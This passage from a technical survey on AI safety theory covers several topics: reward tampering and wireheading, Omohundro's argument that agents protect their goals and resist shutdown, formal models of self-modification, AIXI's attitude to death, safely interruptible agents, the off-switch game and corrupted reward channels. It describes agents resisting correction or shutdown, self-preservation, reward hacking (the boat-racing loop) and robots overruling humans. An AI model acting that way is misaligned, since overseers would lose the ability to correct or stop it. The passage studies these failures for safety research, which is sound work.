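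The argument that the agent learns $u^*$ also assumes that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, so the agent doesn't tamper, and the observed reward therefore equals the inner reward. Everitt and Hutter defend the assumption by arguing that tampering usually takes effort, which an agent with nothing to gain won't make. They add that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and they expect the agent to prefer good information. The argument about effort is reasonable for an elaborate attack on a reward channel, but it doesn't apply to a sensor that breaks by accident, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues included in the problem a year later. The argument about information doesn't apply in a one-step model, because the agent makes no later decision that could use the information.

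Finally, the result depends on which utility functions are on the agent's list. A function can reward delusion, for instance by defining the utility of a state as whatever the sensor reports there. An agent that gave this function substantial weight would rig its sensor to satisfy it, and no observation could count against the function, because it agrees with every reward the agent sees. Hibbard's remedy has the same problem, since a utility function over states may include the state of the sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that the problem disappears if no function on the list depends on the delusion function, and that it stays small if the dependence is slight. To keep the dependence slight, they suggested scoring many small pieces of the state separately and adding up the scores, so that the sensor would contribute only a small part of the total. That would suit a principal who cares about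 all parts of the world about equally. They also thought that functions which reward delusion might start with too little prior weight to matter, and that a list of all computable utility functions might therefore be safe, though they did not prove this.

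## Self-modification, death and shutdown

Everitt and Hutter's consistency constraint removes an agent's motive to corrupt its evidence. But an agent with access to its own hardware might also rewrite its values or the program that acts on them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every advanced system will protect its utility function from such changes and itself from harm.

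### Omohundro's argument

The case for goal protection rests on four premises:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that it expects to serve its current goal best.
2. A sufficiently capable system can change its own software, including its goal, and can predict the effects of doing so.
3. After a change of goal, the system will pursue the new goal from then on.
4. Pursuing a different goal will usually achieve less of the current one.

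It follows that the system will normally leave its goal alone and will resist anyone who tries to change it.

Omohundro drew the first premise from the theory of expected utility. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A system that examines its own design has reason to remove such inconsistencies, and a system without them acts as if it maximised expected utility.

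Omohundro's running example was a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he considers someone who tries to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. It also resists being unplugged, because an unplugged robot wins no games and its utility function doesn't penalize harming the person trying to unplug it.

The word "usually" in the fourth premise allows for exceptions, and Omohundro listed three. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. A system might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and show this to its rivals to deter them. In 2013 Omohundro added another exception for systems under threat, such as a defeated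 military system that accepts partly changed goals to avoid destruction. Each change serves the goal the system has when it makes it, so the exceptions fit the first premise.

The premises don't specify how the agent calculates what serves its goal. It has to predict who will choose its later actions, and it has to judge the results by some utility function. A designer can get either step wrong.

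### A model in which actions choose the next agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, a local research workshop supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In its model, each action is a pair $a_t=(\breve a_t,\pi_{t+1})$, where $\breve a_t$ acts on the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. In a second version, the action is $(\breve a_t,u_{t+1})$, where $u_{t+1}$ is the agent's next utility function, and the later agent follows whatever policy is best under that function.

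The model covers both deliberate rewriting of code and accidents, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning algorithm follows one fixed rule from histories to actions even as its behaviour changes with new data.

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent can make any modification at any step. This overstates what real agents could do, but if an agent with unlimited power to modify itself chooses not to, the same reasoning applies to agents with less power. They also assumed that neither the agent's utility nor its percepts depend on the modifications themselves, so there is no direct penalty for making one.

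Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and who has won, and its initial utility function $u_1$ is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

### Three value functions

Whether the agent submits the command depends on two features of its value function. The agent may judge the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It may also assume that its current policy will choose its later actions, or recognise that a modified policy will choose them. Write $h$ for the history, $h'$ for the history after one more action and percept, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor applied at each step. The three value functions are

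$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of continuing, calculated by the same rule as the $Q$ on its left. The superscript shows which policy the agent expects to follow, and a subscript $t$ means the agent keeps judging by $u_t$ at every later step.

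Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Suppose also that the chess agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it plays well and 0.1 if it chooses moves arbitrarily.

| Agent | Utility function used | Policy assumed for later actions | Value of keeping $u_1$ | Value of switching to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
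| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the constant utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that a policy which always selects this function attains the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, after every history. Once the agent has switched, it has no reason to play good chess. They suggest that in the worst case it cares only about surviving and keeping its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead become indifferent to being shut down, and they left open which outcome to expect.

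The ignorant agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and to staying unchanged, because it assumes that it will go on acting as before either way. It therefore has no motive to seek or avoid self-modification, and may modify itself by accident. AIXI belongs in this category because its equation can't represent changes to the agent itself.

The realistic agent predicts that a successor with a changed utility function would have no preference among chess moves. It assigns 0.6 to the present step and 0.1 to each later step, so it values the change at $0.6+0.9\times 0.1\times 10=1.5$ and leaves its utility function alone. The same rule appears in later work on reward tampering as current-reward-function optimisation.

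The general theorem is that if the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function, then every policy $\pi_t$ that the agent later adopts chooses actions as good as those $\pi_1$ would have chosen:

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's policy at step $t$ is optimal, and the agent is considering a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so adopting that successor would lower the expected value. The agent would therefore not adopt it, so the next policy must be optimal too.

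The agent may still change itself in ways that don't affect its results, such as making the same decisions with faster code. Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this is also true of the ignorant agent, which is indifferent to modifying itself. The newer theorem shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent allows only self-modifications that don't affect its results.

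*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals. It argues that an agent which abandons a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment at which the agent fails to pursue a goal it has. The realistic agent avoids this problem because choosing a new utility function is itself an action, which the agent evaluates while it still has $u_1$, and under $u_1$ that action scores 1.5 instead of 6. An agent that maximises expected utility this way will keep its goal, whether or not rationality requires it to. The objection works better against the broader claim that any rational agent will keep its goals, since whether an agent does so depends on its decision rule.

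### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem holds only on-policy, meaning for histories that the agent's own choices produce. A realistic agent may adopt a successor that would act terribly in situations the agent never expects to reach. This does no harm if the agent's model is right, but the theorem gives no assurance about an agent that reaches a situation it had ruled out. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It covers only changes to the utility function or policy, so the chess agent could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

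The agent protects $u_1$ even when $u_1$ is not quite what its designers wanted, which causes three further problems. The most serious concerns corrigibility, which Yudkowsky defines in *Interruptibility* as an advanced agent's willingness to let its creators correct what they see as their mistakes. If the designers of the chess agent discover that they should have asked for something else and try to give it a new utility function, the realistic agent will resist because the change would produce less $u_1$-utility. It avoids switching its utility function to the constant 1 for the same reason.

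A realistic agent whose utility function is meant to change with the evidence may also rewrite itself to stop learning, for the same reason that Armstrong's agent avoided asking about cake and death. It may remove a built-in tendency to explore as well, because it estimates that most exploratory actions lower its expected utility.

Even without these problems, the guarantee requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose initial choice may fall short of the best by a small amount $\varepsilon$. From the first step, a loss $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent can therefore adopt a successor that will lose as much as

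$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

by that time and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it has reached the maximum of 10. At that point the agent's successor may be worthless by the original standard.

Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in their model. If a perfect optimiser has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)=0.2$, a limit that does not grow over time. Such an agent has no reason to hand over to a successor that looks worse by its slightly mistaken standard. Tětek and colleagues stress that these results are worst cases and assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. The exponential loss matters only to people who care about the distant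 future more than the agent does, though that probably includes most people who would deploy an agent for a long time.

### Death as missing probability

Omohundro also claimed that agents protect their own existence. AIXI's equation has no term for the agent's existence, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found something in the mathematics that could play the part. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts at some point, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective probability distribution a semimeasure. The missing amount after history $h$ and action $a$ is

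$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

If an environment assigns probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another, and zero to the rest, the probabilities sum to 0.8. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as a 20% chance that no percept arrives. The agent's policy needs a percept to choose its next action, so without one the interaction ends, which they call death.

The value function sums rewards only over futures in which percepts keep arriving, so death adds nothing to the total. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Designers do not have to choose this reward. Whether death is attractive to the agent depends on the rewards for staying alive.

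Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either carry on, for an average reward of 0.3 per step, or do something that will certainly kill it. Dying is worth 0, so the agent carries on. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the possible range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$. Carrying on is then worth −0.7 per step on average, but dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. In an environment without missing probability, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

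AIμ is a version of AIXI that knows the true environment from the start. It provably never takes an action that is certain to kill it if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it provably takes a fatal action whenever one is available. AIXI plans with the same kind of value function but has to estimate its chance of dying.

Positive rewards don't make an agent cautious about smaller risks of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where one action always gives a reward of 1, while another has an equal chance of giving a reward of 2 or ending the interaction. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth only 2/3. Subtracting more than 0.5 from both rewards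 reverses the preference. If a designer subtracts 0.75, for example, the rewards become 0.25 and 1.25, which makes the safe policy worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42. The agent then accepts a 50% risk of death at every step, even though both rewards are still positive.

### How survival misleads AIXI

AIXI learns about danger from its own history, which contains only steps that it survived. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives equal weight to two environments that look the same, except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and the other never does. Each step survived multiplies the odds of the dangerous one by 0.9. After 10 steps its weight has fallen from 50% to about 26%, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%, even if the agent really is in the dangerous environment. (Only about one agent in 200 would survive that long there.)

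Martin and colleagues proved that each time AIXI survives a risk of death, its belief in the true environment falls relative to its belief in an otherwise identical environment without that risk. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path tends to 0, so it becomes overconfident about the risks it keeps taking. But it may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it always stays away from the edge of a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping and has no reason to think that it would survive the fall.

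Martin and colleagues tentatively proposed restricting an agent's rewards to a negative range as a safety device. The agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Unlike most tripwires, this wouldn't require designers to specify a forbidden behaviour, which the agent could try to evade. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in itself, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. Another difficulty is that being restarted would mean more negative rewards, so an agent that foresaw this would have an incentive to make sure nobody could restart it.

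Interpreting missing probability as death is open to doubt. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and a program may stop making predictions for reasons unrelated to any threat to the agent. They consider it just as natural to treat missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. An agent might then assume the worst continuation, with the lowest possible reward at every step. Shifting the whole reward range would shift that worst case too, so the shift would no longer turn a cautious agent into a suicidal one. The 2016 theorems are correct for the standard value function, but they don't establish that a real agent's attitude to shutdown would depend on where its reward scale starts.

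### Agents that don't learn to avoid interruption

An operator may want to pause an agent and then let it continue. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how to keep a learning agent from treating these interruptions as part of its task. Orseau was by then at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong was at the University of Oxford and MIRI.

In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator switches the robot off and carries it inside to protect it, so it gets no reward. This lowers the expected reward for an outdoor box to 0.5, and the operator's interventions unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

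To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong modelled an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy and left the environment as it was. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one it follows when interrupted, its behaviour is

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $I(h)$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent is then interrupted. This probability must start below 1 and approach 1 over time, because constant interruptions early on could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn its task. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the best policy for a world without interruptions. The definition has a strong form, in which the shortfall in value goes to 0, and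 a weak form, in which only the average shortfall over time does.

An agent that simply maximises reward under interruption fails this test. In a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can stay in the first state and collect 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move to the second state and collect 1 per step, for a total of 2. If the operator interrupts it in the second state at least half the time, the total there falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state and never enters the one where the operator could interrupt it.

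Standard algorithms differ on a detail of how they learn. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After a step that gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\quad\text{(Q-learning)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\quad\text{(Sarsa)}.$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if the operator forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions lower its estimates.

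| Algorithm | Safely interruptible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | Forced actions don't enter its estimate of the best next action |
| Sarsa | No | It learns the value of being interrupted |
| Safe Sarsa | Yes | Its updates use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one |
| AIXI | Poor candidate | It isn't asymptotically optimal even without interruptions |
| An exploring universal agent from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), slightly modified | Weakly | It follows the first model on a list that fits its history, with bursts of random exploration |
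| Methods that adjust a policy directly | Unclear | Orseau and Armstrong left this open |

The proofs for the Q-learning and Sarsa variants assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The proof for the universal agent doesn't assume this, but it covers only deterministic computable environments. The agent also takes a long time to become reliably interruptible. In the theorem, the button works with probability $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$, which is about 93% after a million steps.

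Orseau and Armstrong presented this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system must resist being stopped. It does show that an agent can be a very capable learner without resisting interruption. But the agent is indifferent to interruption much as the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it has no motive to disable the button or to keep it working. The warehouse robot would also keep walking into the rain as if nobody would ever collect it. Orseau and Armstrong noted a similar problem with scheduled stops, where one would want the agent to finish or secure its work beforehand, and thought that this might need a completely different solution. DeepMind later included interruption and self-modification among its gridworld safety tests.

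### The off-switch game

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) from the Canberra group sorted proposals for corrigibility into four kinds. Designers can make an agent indifferent to being stopped, keep it ignorant of the possibility, make it prefer death, or make it uncertain about what people want. The group studied uncertainty, which gives the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown because it tries to maximise a human's utility function but believes that the human knows that function better.

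*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model in which a robot is considering an action whose utility to the human, $U_a$, the human knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait and let the human either allow the action or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when $U_a$ is positive, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. If $U_a$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the expected utility is 2 for acting at once and 6 for waiting for a rational human to decide.

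To account for human mistakes, the original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs followed a normal distribution and that human error followed a particular formula. Wängberg and colleagues removed both restrictions. The human has only two options, so any mistake means choosing the worse one. The researchers could therefore treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which let them use standard game theory.

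The robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers. These are the probability $p^+$ that the action is good, its average utility $e^+$ when good and $e^-$ when bad, and the probabilities $r^+$ and $r^-$ that the human decides correctly in each case. With $p^-=1-p^+$, the expected utilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & p^+e^+ + p^-e^-\\
\text{wait:}\quad & p^+r^+e^+ + p^-(1-r^-)\,e^-
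\end{aligned}$$

and 0 for switching off. (The published theorem has $r^-$ in place of $1-r^-$, though the last line of its proof is right. The corollary comparing the two actions has a different slip, with $-r^+$ in place of $1-r^+$.) The robot should act without asking if

$$p^+(1-r^+)\,e^+ + p^-r^-e^- > 0,$$

that is, if the good actions that the human would wrongly veto are worth more than the bad ones that the human would rightly stop.

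In the example, if the human is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth $0.6\times0.9\times10-0.4\times0.1\times10=5$, and the robot waits. If the human is right only half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot acts. Waiting and acting are worth the same when the human is right 60% of the time, which is also the robot's confidence that the action is good. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the human is equally reliable whether the action is good or bad, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human's reliability exceeds its own confidence.

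Uncertainty therefore supports corrigibility only while it lasts. A robot that is 95% sure will overrule a person who is right 94% of the time, and as it learns more about what people want, it will defer to fewer of them. Overruling is the right choice if the robot's confidence is justified. But the same formula also lets the robot overrule people when its model of their preferences is badly wrong, which is when they are most likely to need the off switch.

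Even when the human is perfectly rational, an AI may have reason to act without asking if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that runs code to delete files for a user. Only the user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version its code is compatible with. Running the newer code on the older system crashes the computer. If the assistant asks first, the user has to decide without knowing which kind of code it has, and may refuse code that would have worked. The best joint plan can therefore have the assistant run some code without asking, even though both want the same outcome.

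## Learning from corrupted rewards

A reward signal can be wrong even if the agent never tried to falsify it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game, where the score depended partly on hitting targets. Without tampering with its sensors or the game's code, the agent found a small lagoon where it could go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have.

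In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues, a group of two ANU and three DeepMind researchers, treated this case and deliberate wireheading as the same problem. They also included a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and an agent that misreads what a person wants. In all four cases the observed reward differs from the true reward, and the agent has to do well by the true one. (Everitt later separated such cases again by their causes.)

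Most reinforcement-learning methods can cope with noise because random errors average out. But the boat's score is wrong in the same direction every time it circles the lagoon, so more practice only makes the agent more confident in the wrong score.

### Corrupt reward decision processes

Everitt and colleagues replaced AIXI's history-dependent environments with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They assumed a finite number of states and let the agent see which one it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the observed reward:

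$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, the corruption function $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. In a state with a working sensor, it leaves the reward unchanged. The agent knows neither the true reward function $\dot R$ nor $C$, only a class of worlds that it might be in.

The measure of success is regret, which compares the agent with one that knew the true world from the start. Let $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $\mu$ over $t$ steps. Its regret is

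$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}G_t(\mu,\pi')-G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The worst-case regret of a policy is its highest regret in any world in the class. Dividing it by $t$ gives an average regret between 0 and 1. An average near 1 means that the agent gets almost no true reward in some world where it could have got almost the maximum.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one that has the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards.

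1. Take any world $\mu$. Its mirror image $\mu^-$ has the same states and transitions, but the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function turns $x$ into $C_s(1-x)$.
2. The two worlds show the agent the same rewards, because $C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both.
3. The true rewards of a state in the two worlds add up to 1. If the agent earns $G$ in $\mu$ over $t$ steps, it earns $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.
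4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The agent's regret there is $M-G$. The highest total in $\mu^-$ is $t-m$, so its regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$.
5. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. In the world where the gap between $M$ and $m$ is widest, $M-m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy.

Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 when it is in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Either the sensor is right, or it swaps the two rewards and the robot's owners want it to bake. A robot that showers for 100 steps has a regret of 0 if the sensor is right and 100 if the rewards are swapped. A robot that divides its time equally between showering and baking has a regret of 50 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

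With more than two states, the agent's position is worse than the theorem shows. Suppose it can move freely among $n$ states that all show the same reward. There must be a state where it spends at most $1/n$ of its time, and that state might have a true reward of 1 while all the others have 0. Its average regret can therefore reach $1-1/n$, and an agent that moves at random and visits every state equally often does no worse. This supports the paper's informal summary that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

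Everitt and colleagues did not find the theorem surprising, since observed reward carries no information about true reward when corruption can take any form. The theorem shows that a designer must assume something about how the two are related, and Everitt and colleagues examine particular assumptions in the rest of the paper.

### Why seeking the true reward isn't enough

The paper's main assumption limits how many states are corrupt. The designers may have made some states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab. Of the remaining risky states, at most $q$ are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that observed reward is always close to true reward, but all their examples violate this. The boat's true reward in the lagoon, for example, is 0, which is far from the observed reward.

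They then assumed an easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state for as long as it chooses. They also assumed that, for any number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Even then, two Bayesian agents can fail almost completely. One maximises expected observed reward, as AIXI does. The other maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence, much like the value reinforcement learner Everitt and Hutter proposed a year earlier. Both agents can have a worst-case average regret as high as $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states.

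For example, suppose there are ten risky states and the agent can reach any of them in one step. After exploring, it has seen the rewards 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The agent that seeks true reward has a prior that counts against a perfect score and makes the state showing 0.9 look best, so it settles there. But in one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt, and the true rewards still satisfy the assumption that high rewards are common. The agent gets 0.1 per step when it could get 1, so its average regret is 0.9, or $1-1/10$. With 1,000 states it would be 0.999.

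The agent never discovers its mistake, because it can observe a state's reward only from inside that state. A different prior would have led it to prefer a different observed reward, but the same construction works for any state that the agent prefers to all others. The argument can fail only if the prior leaves the agent undecided, as a highly uniform one might.

This worst-case result doesn't show that the two agents are equally bad in practice. The agent that seeks true reward has, by definition, the highest expected true reward under its own prior. If that prior is accurate, no agent can do better on average, but this agent fails badly in a world it considered less likely. The agent that seeks observed reward fails whenever a corrupt state shows the highest reward, even if it is sure that the state is corrupt. Treating reward as evidence is therefore an improvement, but the agent still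 relies on a prior over kinds of corruption, and nobody knows how to choose that prior.

### Observing a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check a corrupt state's high reward against observations from other states. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ can learn about the reward of another state $s'$. At each step, the agent sees a randomly chosen state and that state's reward as observed from $s$, with a blank in place of the reward if it can't be observed from there.

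In one example, two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have possible rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt. A pair gives the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$, with a question mark for a reward that the agent can't observe.

| Feedback | Report in $s_1$ | Report in $s_2$ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

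With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both reports to be wrong. With decoupled feedback, either both reports are right or both states are corrupt. The assumption rules out the second case, so the agent can infer the true rewards.

By the general theorem, the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state $s'$, it can observe the reward of $s'$ either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. Observations from a safe state are always correct. With $2q+1$ observing states, at most $q$ are wrong, so the majority is right. The two-state example has only $2q$ observers for each state, and the agent learns the truth only because the reports happen to agree. If they had disagreed, it could not have known which was correct. Under the theorem's condition, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that seeks true reward also falls to 0 over time.

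The theorem's bound on learning time is too loose to be of much practical use. In the proof, the agent takes a random walk, and the bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the bound is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps, although a real random walk would finish far sooner.

Everitt and colleagues named two methods that could plausibly meet the condition. An agent could learn values from stories, which it can hear in many places and which can describe any state. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent could occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of a situation while in a safe place. The researchers recommended combining several sources of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

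The majority vote works against a faulty sensor because the fault depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. It doesn't work against a supervisor with a consistent bias. If the supervisor wrongly approves of the shower, the agent will get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that such errors need different assumptions. Language models that grade other models' work often share errors. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites one in which nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

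*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a later method that separates the feedback from the action taken. At each step the agent picks two actions independently, asks for approval of one, and carries out the other. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the corrupted approval is no more likely to be about tampering, so training doesn't reinforce tampering. The method also requires the agent to seek only immediate approval.

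### Whether an agent uses the extra evidence

The theorem on decoupled feedback assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from its evidence. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do this, using a pair of worlds like those in the no-free-lunch proof. A model reads the log of a game with two options, one of which gives a point. A reporter announces the results, and after four rounds the reports reverse. Either the options have swapped rewards or the reporter has started to say the opposite of the truth. The logs are identical in both cases until the prompt adds one verified record of the reward in a later round. Under the rules, a reporter who starts lying never stops, so this record is enough to show which change occurred.

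The larger models recognised a lying reporter 93% to 100% of the time, but they also often accused honest ones. Qwen2.5-72B called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. Under one reading of the study's rules, the 58% figure is less reliable because the model made reading errors on those prompts. Verdicts on honest reporters also depended on irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered.

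In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked the models which of two new options gave a reward. Even on histories where they had correctly identified the reporter as a liar, the Qwen models answered as if the false reports were true more than 80% of the time. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models that reason before answering may do much better. Still, the experiment separates having enough evidence to diagnose a corrupt channel from acting on that diagnosis, whereas the theorem combines the two.

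### How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can be misled

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent act in the same world. Only the person knows the reward function, and the agent infers it from what the person does. Researchers disagreed about whether such an agent could wirehead. Some argued that it had no reason to corrupt its evidence, since its goal was to learn what the person preferred. Others replied that it saw only the person's actions, which a faulty sensor could distort just as it could distort a reward. Everitt and his co-authors settled the question with a counterexample showing that the agent could wirehead.

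There are two states. The agent can go to either one by itself, or it can let the person's action influence where they go next. Whenever it does this in $s_2$, it sees the person choose the action that favours staying in $s_2$, and half the time they end up in $s_1$. Two hypotheses explain this equally well:

- The person prefers $s_2$ and is trying to stay there, but the action works only half the time.
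- The person prefers $s_1$ and is trying to get there, which also works only half the time, but the agent's sensors in $s_2$ always misreport the action.

The hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent has to rely on its prior. If it considers faulty sensors less likely than working ones, it will conclude that the person prefers $s_2$ and stay there forever. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent's regret is as high as possible.

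The agent fails because all its evidence about the two rewards comes from $s_2$, the corrupt state. The person can't affect what happens in $s_1$, so their actions there are uninformative. In general, a person's action gives the agent evidence mainly about states the person can easily reach, so the agent may not get the $2q+1$ observers it needs. Everitt and colleagues noted that their example took much more work to construct than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, and that this kind of agent may therefore be less vulnerable. The example shows that the agent can be misled, but not how often.

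In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone can't determine a reward function without strong assumptions, citing the no-free-lunch theorem among their reasons. They therefore train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, which serve the same purpose as the safe states in the earlier theorem. The network learns how people's actions, including clumsy ones and gestures, relate to their goals. With enough data, its predictions become as good as the evidence allows, provided that people behave after training as they did in the examples.

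### Quantilisation

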